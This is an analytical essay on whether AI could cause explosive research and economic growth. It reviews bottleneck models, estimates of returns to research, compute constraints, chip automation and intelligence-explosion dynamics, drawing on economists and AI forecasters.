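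Amodei, a former biologist, thinks the returns are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. He guesses from such cases that AI could increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, bringing 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

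He is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both are at least 100 times the normal pace, but the longer period leaves time for several rounds of experiments. He thinks most major discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once, though each would still take some minimum time. So in biology, once researchers think quickly, adding more copies may help more than making them even faster.

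These are the impressions of one former biologist who now runs a company that sells AI. Scientists who make one great discovery also get more money and better students, which helps them make the next. The delay over CRISPR might mean that researchers weren't clever enough, or just that too few were looking, in which case more copies of an average biologist would have helped. Amodei's claim is about having "a lot more talented, creative researchers", which combines numbers and ability.

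### Judgement about what to try

Taste in choosing experiments matters most when experiments are scarce. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year and five of them succeed. Twice as many researchers, or faster ones, would mostly add to the list of experiments waiting to run. A researcher who chose experiments with a 15% chance of success would triple the number of discoveries with the same equipment. The success rate can't go above 100%, so the gain is at most twentyfold, unless better choices also lead to more important discoveries. Extra copies of a researcher can partly make up for poor taste by spending longer comparing proposals, but probably not completely.

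Some forecasters treat research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments to run, separately from the rest of research. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include deciding which experiments to run. The forecasters expect the first such system to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they don't require it.

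Oettl divides research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a solution and testing it. He thinks AI currently helps most with design. For example, it can screen billions of molecules, or lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months. He thinks people still need to judge which questions are worth asking.

His model calculates the productivity of research by multiplying the productivity of its four stages. Making design ten times as productive therefore makes the whole process ten times as productive, however slowly people choose questions. So multiplication alone doesn't imply his claim that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole process. Human judgement becomes the limit only if better designs can't make up for badly chosen questions.

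Judgement may not stay scarce for long either. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste as one reason a shortage of people might slow AI research, but the evidence they cite is mixed. In one study, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, while another found that AI was weak at choosing and carrying out research. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and being right more often about the next step doesn't show that a model can find a new direction for a field.

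AI may also develop judgement faster in some fields than in others. Software researchers can often test a choice within hours, so an AI system could learn from thousands of its own decisions. A system that chose drug targets might wait ten years for clinical trials to show whether it had chosen well.

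## How far do the tasks that AI cannot do hold growth back?

To develop a cancer drug, researchers must find the mutation that drives the cancer, work out the shape and function of the protein it affects, find a compound that blocks the protein, and test the compound on cells, then animals, then people. Every step is necessary, so a step that improves slowly is a weak link that limits the whole project however much the other steps improve.

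Suppose a drug project takes 12 years: four to find the target protein and the compound, two to test the compound on cells and animals, and six for trials on people. If AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take eight years, making it only 1.5 times as fast. More thinking cannot shorten a trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years. Choosing better compounds or running more trials at once could still produce more drugs after the same delay, but extra trials would need more patients, nurses and clinics.

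Such delays matter for the feedback loop because hyperbolic growth is hard to sustain if every round of discovery includes a six-year test.

In a San Francisco Fed talk, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones compares research to walking down a corridor and choosing which doors to open. AI has become good at labelling the doors, which means suggesting what researchers might find if they pursued an idea. Google DeepMind's GNoME, for example, suggested about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew. But a promising material or protein is often only the start of a project, because someone still has to find out whether it is useful.

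### The ceiling on research effort

Economists describe weak links with an equation that combines human and AI work. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI can do, M the amount of AI work and L the amount of human work. If all tasks matter equally and each side spreads its work evenly over its own tasks, research effort is

R = [f · (M/f)^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f) · (L/(1−f))^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

Here θ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, M/f is the work that goes into each AI task, and L/(1−f) is the work that goes into each human task. When θ is below 1, the exponent (θ−1)/θ is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as M grows without limit. That leaves

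R = L · (1−f)^(−1/(1−θ))

Without AI, research effort would be L. The most that AI can multiply it by is therefore (1−f)^(−1/(1−θ)).

If there are 100 human researchers, AI can do 90% of the tasks and θ is 0.5, effort cannot exceed 100 times its original level. Adding 10,000 AI researchers multiplies effort by 55. Adding another 990,000 raises it to only 99 times the original level, because by then nearly all the delay comes from the 10% of tasks that people do.

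| Share of tasks AI does | Ceiling, θ near 0 | Ceiling, θ = 0.3 | Ceiling, θ = 0.5 | Ceiling, θ = 0.7 | Eventual gain in technology, θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | about 2,200 times | 4.4 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 4.6 million times | 19 times |

When θ is close to 0, the whole gain comes from people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI takes over half of the tasks, for example, twice as many people can work on each of the others. At higher values, plentiful AI work also makes up for some of the shortage of human work. At θ = 1, research effort has no ceiling, and more AI work always raises it, though less than proportionally.

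The last column assumes returns to research, r, of 0.32 and a constant number of human researchers. With that value of r, even a 10,000-fold rise in research effort would eventually make technology only 19 times as advanced, because ideas get harder to find.

### Counting research tasks by what they cost

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so f is hard to measure. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, avoids this problem by weighting tasks by cost. In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget buys human or machine work for each task, whichever is cheaper. The ceiling formula still holds, with the share of research spending replacing the share of tasks. About two thirds of research spending goes on labour and one third on everything else. He mostly uses a value equivalent to θ = 0.5, which gives these limits.

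| Change | Most that progress could speed up |
|---|---|
| All existing research machines become infinitely productive | 2.25 times |
| Only half of them do, because AI can't improve a particle accelerator or a building | 1.44 times |
| All of them do, and AI takes over 25% of what people do | 4 times |
| All of them do, and AI takes over 90% of what people do | 225 times |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold. With θ at 0.5, AI would have to take over about half of researchers' present tasks to achieve this, however good it was at the tasks it already did. If it took over 60%, research machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive. At 80%, ten times would be enough. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore not produce a tenfold speedup if more than half of researchers' tasks had to be done away from a computer.

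AI could speed up progress more in some fields than in others. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so a superintelligent AI could multiply progress in them enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments, so the speedup there would probably be smaller. These estimates are for the initial speedup, which would fade in any field where ideas get harder to find.

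Much depends on θ. Raising it from 0.5 to two thirds lowers the minimum share of researchers' tasks that AI would have to take over for a tenfold gain from about half to about 30%. Benjamin Jones's main evidence for 0.5 is a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found a median of about 0.5 across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But the study looked at how the people on a team combine. Even if a brilliant co-author can't make up for a weak one, that doesn't tell us how far abundant AI analysis could make up for a shortage of experiments.

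He also points out that AI could matter a great deal without a tenfold gain. If it raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards would rise about 50-fold over 150 years instead of about 15-fold.

### Slow sectors in the rest of the economy

Weak links can hold back a whole economy as well as a single project. In their 2019 paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled an economy in which machines gradually take over more tasks, while the productivity of people and machines at each task stays the same. They drew on William Baumol's observation from the 1960s that when an industry improves quickly, its products get cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Growth then depends more and more on whatever is hard to improve. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) sum up the result in *Bridging Distant Ideas*: even if AI replaces people in generating ideas,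 the sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded.

To see how quickly this can happen, suppose two sectors start at the same size and keep the same workers and equipment. One becomes 10% more productive every year and the other 1%. If θ between them is 0.5, total output grows by about 5% in the first year, but growth falls to 1.9% a year after 25 years and 1.1% after 50. By then the fast sector is over 100 times as productive as at the start, yet it accounts for less than 2% of spending.

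Slow tasks limit progress within each field of research, and slow fields limit economic growth, which Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". Health is similar, since someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia. AI would have to speed up most tasks in most research fields to raise overall growth tenfold.

### What past automation contributed

Whether this would happen with AI depends partly on how strongly weak links have held back growth so far. Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure this for the United States since 1950 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. (Charles Jones also proposed the equation in which ideas get harder to find.) They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year,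 machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

Jones and Tonetti set θ at 0.3, the average in a review of studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Moving the same workers onto ever fewer tasks would alone have added 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. People getting better at the tasks they kept, together with all other sources of productivity growth, therefore contributed about −0.1% a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

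Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because better machines add little once the tasks they don't do limit output.

The estimate is fragile. With θ at 0.1 the loss is 57%, and with θ at 0.5 it is 134%, which would mean productivity had fallen. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is twice the true value, machines' advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The instructions Jones and Tonetti print for the car industry refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, a phrase apparently left over from the version for agriculture.

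The draft is labelled preliminary, and its estimates have already changed. The February abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put machines' advantage at 5 points a year or more, while the March draft puts it at 3 points or more across all the industries studied. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation, though this figure may not measure quite the same thing as the 87%.

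Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if everything it does now became infinitely productive, output would rise by about 2% with θ at 0.5, and by less than 1% with θ at 0.3. If all the thinking that people are paid for, about a third of the economy, became infinitely productive, output would rise by just under a fifth with θ at 0.3, assuming workers and equipment stayed at their current tasks. If the freed workers and equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, output would rise by nearly 80%. The software estimates also leave out any additional tasks that better software could automate, and Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to automating additional tasks.

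Weak links could also magnify damage. If a process has 100 equally important tasks, θ is 0.5, and one task's output falls to a hundredth of its normal level, total output falls by about half. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its risks closer, since someone could use an AI with superhuman coding skills to hack the financial system.

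### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the coming decades, with machines taking over tasks in both research and production. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate. In one version, all machines keep improving at their past rate across private business, and in the other, at their past rate in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
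|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people in annual improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | explosive, but only after 2100 | infinite income before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | growth eventually falls to a low rate | growth eventually falls to a low rate |

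In the slower version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at its old rate. For about 75 years, it also makes almost no difference whether machines can do every task or only 97% of them. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth slowly climbs towards 19% a year without exploding. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers weak links the main reason for the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies. He quotes figures from an earlier draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040.

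Bayesian Investor's July 2026 blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* reports that a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses a θ of 0.2 and that its fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%. The paper's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, so they barely cover the AI systems that might break the pattern. Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario allows for such a break, but only up to the speed of the computer industry.

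### Taking over the remaining tasks fast enough

The ceiling on growth is fixed only if AI stops taking over tasks, so Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode with θ below 1 if automation spreads quickly enough.

The required speed follows from the ceiling formula. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the remaining human tasks each year. The ceiling is (1−f) raised to the power −1/(1−θ), so it rises at a rate of x/(1−θ). If AI labour grows faster than human labour by g a year, the ceiling keeps up only if

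x ≥ (1−θ) · g

These are continuously compounded rates. If AI labour doubled every year relative to human labour, AI would have to take on 29% of the remaining human tasks each year for the ceiling to keep up with a θ of 0.5, or 38% with Jones and Tonetti's θ of 0.3. They estimate that the historical pace has been about 1.7% a year across private business and 4% in the computer industry. At 1.7% a year and a θ of 0.5, the ceiling rises by only about 3.4% a year, and AI labour would soon far exceed it.

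In an explosion, each doubling of AI labour takes less time than the last, so AI has to take over tasks ever faster. With θ at 0.5, each doubling requires the human share of tasks to shrink by another 29%. After 20 doublings, AI labour has grown about a millionfold, and people can be doing only about a thousandth of the tasks they did at the start. The explosion must therefore eventually stop if there is even one task that AI can never do.

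Fast growth could still last for a long time. If people always had to do 1% of research tasks, research effort could rise up to 10,000-fold with θ at 0.5, or 720-fold with θ at 0.3. A society that had multiplied its research effort a thousandfold would have changed enormously. The objection that some tasks will always need people is therefore a strong argument against infinite growth, but a much weaker one against several decades of very fast growth.

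How soon AI might do the remaining tasks is mostly guesswork. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some of them for at least several decades, and give examples such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping someone with dementia through a confused night. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks the economy needs for growth. This forecast is based on a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, which the blogger extends to physical work. The blogger cites two papers on robot dexterity in support, but they are weak evidence that robots will replace electricians within a few years.

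The post argues more convincingly that the value of θ matters much less once people are no longer the weak link. Investment can multiply robot nurses as easily as any other machine, and the blogger expects later limits to look more like shortages of energy. This is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth accelerates sharply once machines can do every task. But the argument doesn't cover steps that are slow for reasons other than a shortage of workers, such as a five-year trial, which would still take five years if robots ran every part of it.

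### Why earlier research tools caused no explosion

Computers, microscopes and telescopes already do parts of research far better than people can. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that each of us has 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times as productive. Benjamin Jones gives an example from economics. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, but his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up nearly as much, which he takes as strong evidence that θ is low.

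The example is strong evidence about θ only if inverting matrices was a large part of research to begin with. A working life of 80,000 hours is about five million minutes, so the computer is about five million times as fast. If inverting matrices were 1% of an economist's work, that would speed up research by 2% with θ at 0.5, and by only 17% with θ at 1, where the gain has no ceiling. Either gain would be hard to notice when spread over several decades. If the task were 5% of the work, the gains would be 11% and 116%.

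Spending on computers is more informative. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If θ were above 1, we would expect cheaper computing to raise computers' share of spending. But the share also rises when computers take over new tasks, so its fall shows only that computers improved faster than they spread to new tasks. AI that took over much more human work could reverse the decline.

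Past tools also changed which questions people studied. Hill and Stein, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, studied the effects of AlphaFold2, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. This suggests that missing structures had been holding some research back. It doesn't show whether more drugs will follow, since a drug based on one of these proteins would still need trials.

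None of these tools took over most of the work in a field, so the ceiling formula wouldn't predict an explosion from any of them. Jones observes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. New tools can also create new work for people. Bronwyn Hall, commenting on Benjamin Jones's paper, says that computers transformed important parts of particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important research tasks. If AI has the same effect, the share of tasks it does could rise much more slowly than its abilities. But AI, unlike a telescope, might also learn to do the new tasks.

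## Can the loop close before chip and energy production are automated?

AI could speed up its own development before machines can build a chip factory or a power station, because much of AI research consists of writing and testing software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by how much of the supply chain AI has to take over. In the software-only loop, AI finds better algorithms, so the same chips can run more AI researchers or more capable ones. In the second loop, AI also improves chip technology, so each new chip does more. In the third, machines run the whole supply chain, from chip factories to power stations, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

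The software-only loop could run fastest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. The paper's 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

They also estimate how many AI researchers existing chips could run. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems, and that the company would stop serving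 customers. Even at the low end, a shortage of researchers would not hold the company back.

### When does better software speed itself up?

Let A now stand for software efficiency, the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing. If AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and Jones's equation becomes

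dA/dt ∝ A^λ · A^(1−β)

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, so returns to research, r, must exceed 1. The loop through general research needed an r of only 0.6 because each idea also helped fund new equipment and more researchers, but here no new equipment is added. With λ at 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 19% more if r is 0.8.

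A value of r just under 1 could still bring enormous progress. Suppose r is 0.825 and AI makes software research ten times as fast on the day it takes over. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months, so at first it would double in about two weeks. Progress would then slow to its old pace after a little over two years. By that time, software would be about 50,000 times as efficient as when AI took over, compared with about 70 times if progress had stayed at the old pace. This example sets λ to 1 and assumes that research slows only because new ideas get harder to find.

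It also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops that assumption and separates two effects of better technology. A 1% improvement raises the research that each chip can do by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If θ between tasks is below 1, then by the earlier rule for weak links, μ must be at least (1 − θ) · η to keep the human tasks from becoming the limit. With θ at 0.5 and η at 1, every 1% improvement would have to remove at least 0.5% of the remaining human tasks. Making an existing system cheaper to run doesn't remove any of them, so a company that only cut its costs would eventually have millions of AI researchers waiting for a few people to finish their tasks.

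### Estimates from chess, vision and language

Chess programs provide the best data on r for software, because their ratings show how much they improve from year to year. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found an r of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and colleagues use a value of about 1 for software in their growth model. The common shortcut of dividing the technology's growth rate by that of research effort would have given a higher figure for chess, probably much too high.

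Even in computer chess, the evidence that effort drives progress is weak. The link is statistically significant, but programmers may have worked more because the program was improving, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho could not correct for that.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied AI itself in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The table shows the 90% likely range from each study.

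| Kind of software | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | not studied | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 1.28 to 6.90 | not studied |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within limits) | 0.25 to 3.10 | not studied |

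Most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The range for language models lies just above 1, but the number of papers on language is a poor measure of the research behind these models. The Transformer, the design most language models use, relies on a technique inspired by work in computer vision, which a count of language papers largely leaves out.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. If software has improved at a steady rate,

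r = (growth of software efficiency) / (growth of research inputs)

Software efficiency tripled each year, which is a growth rate of 1.1 in continuously compounded terms. On the same basis, spending on computing grew by 1.3 and staff by 0.85. The calculation gives computing two thirds of the weight, since OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computing and $700 million on salaries in 2024, and other adjustments raise computing's share. Research inputs therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, and dividing software growth by input growth gives an r of 0.96. Varying the weight within its estimated range of 0.59 to 0.75 changes r by less than 0.04. The estimate of software progress matters far more. If efficiency had quadrupled each year, r would be 1.2.

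OpenAI's researchers also draw on work from universities, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. Counting that work would lower the growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. Chan and colleagues mention that the estimate could instead be too high, because all of these data come from years when computing power was growing quickly and some inventions pay off only at large scale. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains when a company trains it with a lot of computing and fairly small ones otherwise. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on more chips, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

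Taken together, the estimates make an r near 1 likely and leave it open which side of 1 the true value lies on.

### Ten times the speed in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues calculate what would follow if the higher estimates held. They average Ho and Whitfill's central values to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes the growth rate of software efficiency, A, proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months, when software would be about 360 times as efficient.

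The same series of doublings would reach infinity less than two months later, so the equations must stop describing real research somewhere near this point. Chan and colleagues accept this, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and chip speed is limited.

The speed depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries 2.6 times as frequent. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, progress would take just over three and a half years to become ten times as fast. Software would also have to improve about 15-million-fold on the way, instead of 360-fold, and nobody knows whether algorithms have that much room for improvement.

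Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. Developers have got around this in mathematics and programming by having models learn from whether their own attempts succeed. An AI system can test a change to AI software in the same way. A theory about ageing has to be tested on living subjects, which is slow, so a loop in software might produce systems that are very good at AI research but only modestly better at biology.

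### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

An AI research company has to divide its chips between running AI researchers, testing their ideas, and training the next model. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate inputs because a shortage of any one could weaken the loop. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it may not let them run more experiments.

If experiments cannot increase, the most that unlimited researchers can multiply research effort by is

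(experiments' share of research cost)^(−θ/(1−θ))

where θ now measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. A researcher who thinks longer may design one good test in place of three careless ones, but at some point she has to run it.

| θ between thinking and experiments | Ceiling if experiments are half the cost | Ceiling if they are two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
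| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.9 | about 500 times | 38 times |

A fivefold ceiling would end the acceleration quickly. With λ and β both at 1, progress would start at up to five times its old speed and return to the old speed once software had become five times as efficient. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a θ of about 0.83 in its main example, where unlimited AI researchers speed up software progress about 30 times. The case for or against an explosion therefore depends heavily on whether θ is 0.7 or 0.83, and most economic data aren't precise enough to tell such values apart.

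Even a θ of exactly 1, where there is no ceiling, would weaken the loop. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r must then be multiplied by thinking's share of research costs, which is about one third. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and the one based on OpenAI falls to 0.32, all well below the threshold.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate θ for leading AI companies. Economists usually infer such a number from how firms respond to prices. If firms shift their spending towards computing when it becomes cheaper relative to salaries, computing and labour are probably substitutes.

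Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the test. When they measured computing by its total amount, it appeared to be a strong substitute for researchers, so the loop could accelerate without more chips. When they allowed for experiments having to grow with the largest models, θ was about zero, meaning that more researchers would achieve almost nothing without more computing. The conflicting results and thin data on research computing and wages leave the question unsettled, but the study shows that the answer depends on how large a useful experiment has to be.

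The main reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same computing. Suppose a useful test needs one unit of computing, and a new algorithm makes everything twice as efficient. If researchers can keep running the same kind of test, each now needs half a unit, so they can run twice as many. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If thinking and testing become more efficient at the same rate, software progress expands both, and r doesn't need to be cut by two thirds.

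But the company would also use the new algorithm to train a more capable model with its hundred units. If a test has to be run at a hundredth of that model's scale to be informative, it still takes one unit, so the company can run no more tests than before. Chan and colleagues make this point about Whitfill and Wu's second version, and conclude that a software-only explosion would not be possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

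*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports work from Josephson's group at the University of Chicago suggesting that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. The Transformer fits this pattern, because a small test would have missed much of its value. However, developers already predict the performance of large models from quite small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. They might also find improvements that need few experiments, for example by proving that an algorithm does unnecessary work.

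We cannot tell from the record of AI companies which of these views is right. OpenAI's spending on computing grew 3.7-fold a year while its staff grew 2.3-fold. Research kept advancing, which is hard to explain if extra computing is useless without extra people. But the largest training runs grew too, so the number of tests near that scale may have changed much less than spending did.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to find out. A company could randomly assign groups of researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how many improvements each group finds. It could also check how often algorithms that perform better in small tests still do so in large ones. Only a few companies have enough chips for the second experiment, and they have published little so far.

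### What chip research adds

Current estimates put the software-only loop close to its threshold at best, so even a little help from chip research could matter. In the growth condition from Davidson and colleagues, software research has a weight of about 1 and hardware research a weight of 5. The table shows the share of tasks that AI would need to take over for growth to become explosive. Its last column uses a lower hardware weight of about 3, based on measuring progress by productivity in chip manufacturing.

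| What AI automates | Share needed, hardware weight 5 | Share needed, hardware weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | about 100% | about 100% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 25% |

Davidson and colleagues give hardware a high weight because each doubling of transistor density has needed little extra research, so a small increase in effort eventually produces a large increase in computing per dollar. A better chip design has no effect until somebody makes the chips, but companies buy new chips every year, so the design can spread through those purchases even if nobody automates the factories.

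How quickly a better chip design spreads depends on how many new chips companies buy. Suppose a new chip does twice as much as the old one for the same price. If a company keeps the same number of chips and replaces a quarter of them each year, its computing power is 25% higher after a year. If it instead doubles its number of chips every year, half of them are new by then, and its computing power is 50% higher than it would have been with the old design.

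The weight of 5 still overstates what AI could contribute if it can only design chips. The weight is based on transistor density, which rose mainly because manufacturers learned to make smaller transistors, using new machines and often new factories. AI that improved circuit layouts for existing factories could help almost immediately, but it would not match the past gains in density on its own. The second loop therefore depends on factories more than its description suggests.

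Davidson and colleagues also simulated fully automating software research while automating 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Output in the model becomes infinite in about six years. The weighted sum is 1.33, made up of 1 for software, 0.25 for hardware, 0.05 for production and 0.03 for general research. Automating 5% of hardware research thus contributes about three quarters of the margin above 1. The result also depends on θ being 1. A delay between inventing a better chip and installing it would postpone the date.

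Under the compute objection, experiments might cut the weight of software to a third, and full software automation would no longer reach the threshold with AI doing 5% of the work elsewhere. But new chips can run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. Allowing for both, AI would have to do about 6% of the work elsewhere, or about 9% if the hardware weight is 3. A shortage of compute for experiments is therefore a serious obstacle to the software-only loop, but a much smaller one once AI also helps make chips, provided that θ is not far below 1.

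Chan and colleagues cite the same growth model as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. Davidson and Korinek worked on both papers, so Chan and colleagues' paper doesn't independently confirm the model. It mainly adds a collection of the separate obstacles and a judgement that software could plausibly overcome them, though Chan and colleagues describe the evidence for that judgement as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

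### How long one round takes

The equations so far assume that improvements feed back continuously, so every small discovery immediately makes all AI researchers a little better. But a company has to finish an improvement before it can use it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one pass through the loop the "generation time" and shows that this time determines whether growth can become infinite at a finite date.

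If every round takes at least three months, a company can complete at most four in a year. Each round multiplies its AI's ability by a finite amount, so the AI's ability after a year is still finite. Ability can become infinite in a limited time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, which requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together take two years. If the nth round takes 12/n months, giving rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and so on, the rounds also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

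The size of each gain matters much less for this question. With the first series, even adding a fixed amount in every round would produce infinite growth after two years. If every round took the same time, squaring the AI's ability in each one would produce growth faster than any exponential, but it would never become infinite. Ord concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely to keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite.

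Nobody expects infinite ability, so Ord's result matters in practice mainly for what happens when the rounds stop getting shorter. Suppose each round makes AI 50% better, and a company shortens its rounds from six months to one. Its AI goes from improving 2.25-fold a year to improving about 130-fold. The growth rate rises steeply during the change, which might look like the start of hyperbolic growth, and then stays constant. Ord thinks a sequence like this is plausible, with a period at human speed, an acceleration, steady growth at machine speed, and finally a slowdown as the technology nears some ceiling.

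Early measurements could therefore mislead. If AI's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, many people would take that for hyperbolic growth. But if the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, ability would never become infinite. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, because the growth rate alone isn't enough to tell which path the companies are on.

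How short a round can get depends on what AI is improving. An AI agent can take seconds to rewrite the program that organises its work, but this leaves the underlying model unchanged, and Ord thinks the gains would soon run out. A round that improves the methods for a model's initial training takes months. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can last three months or more. They suggest that companies could shorten the wait by improving one model repeatedly after its initial training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given ability sooner, but say it's unclear how much either would help.

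This makes the 17-month calculation look less secure. It contains nine doublings, the last of which takes about two weeks. That pace would be possible if most improvements came from changes to an existing model. If each improvement required a new three-month training run, the company would have time for only five, and each would have to bring a much larger gain.

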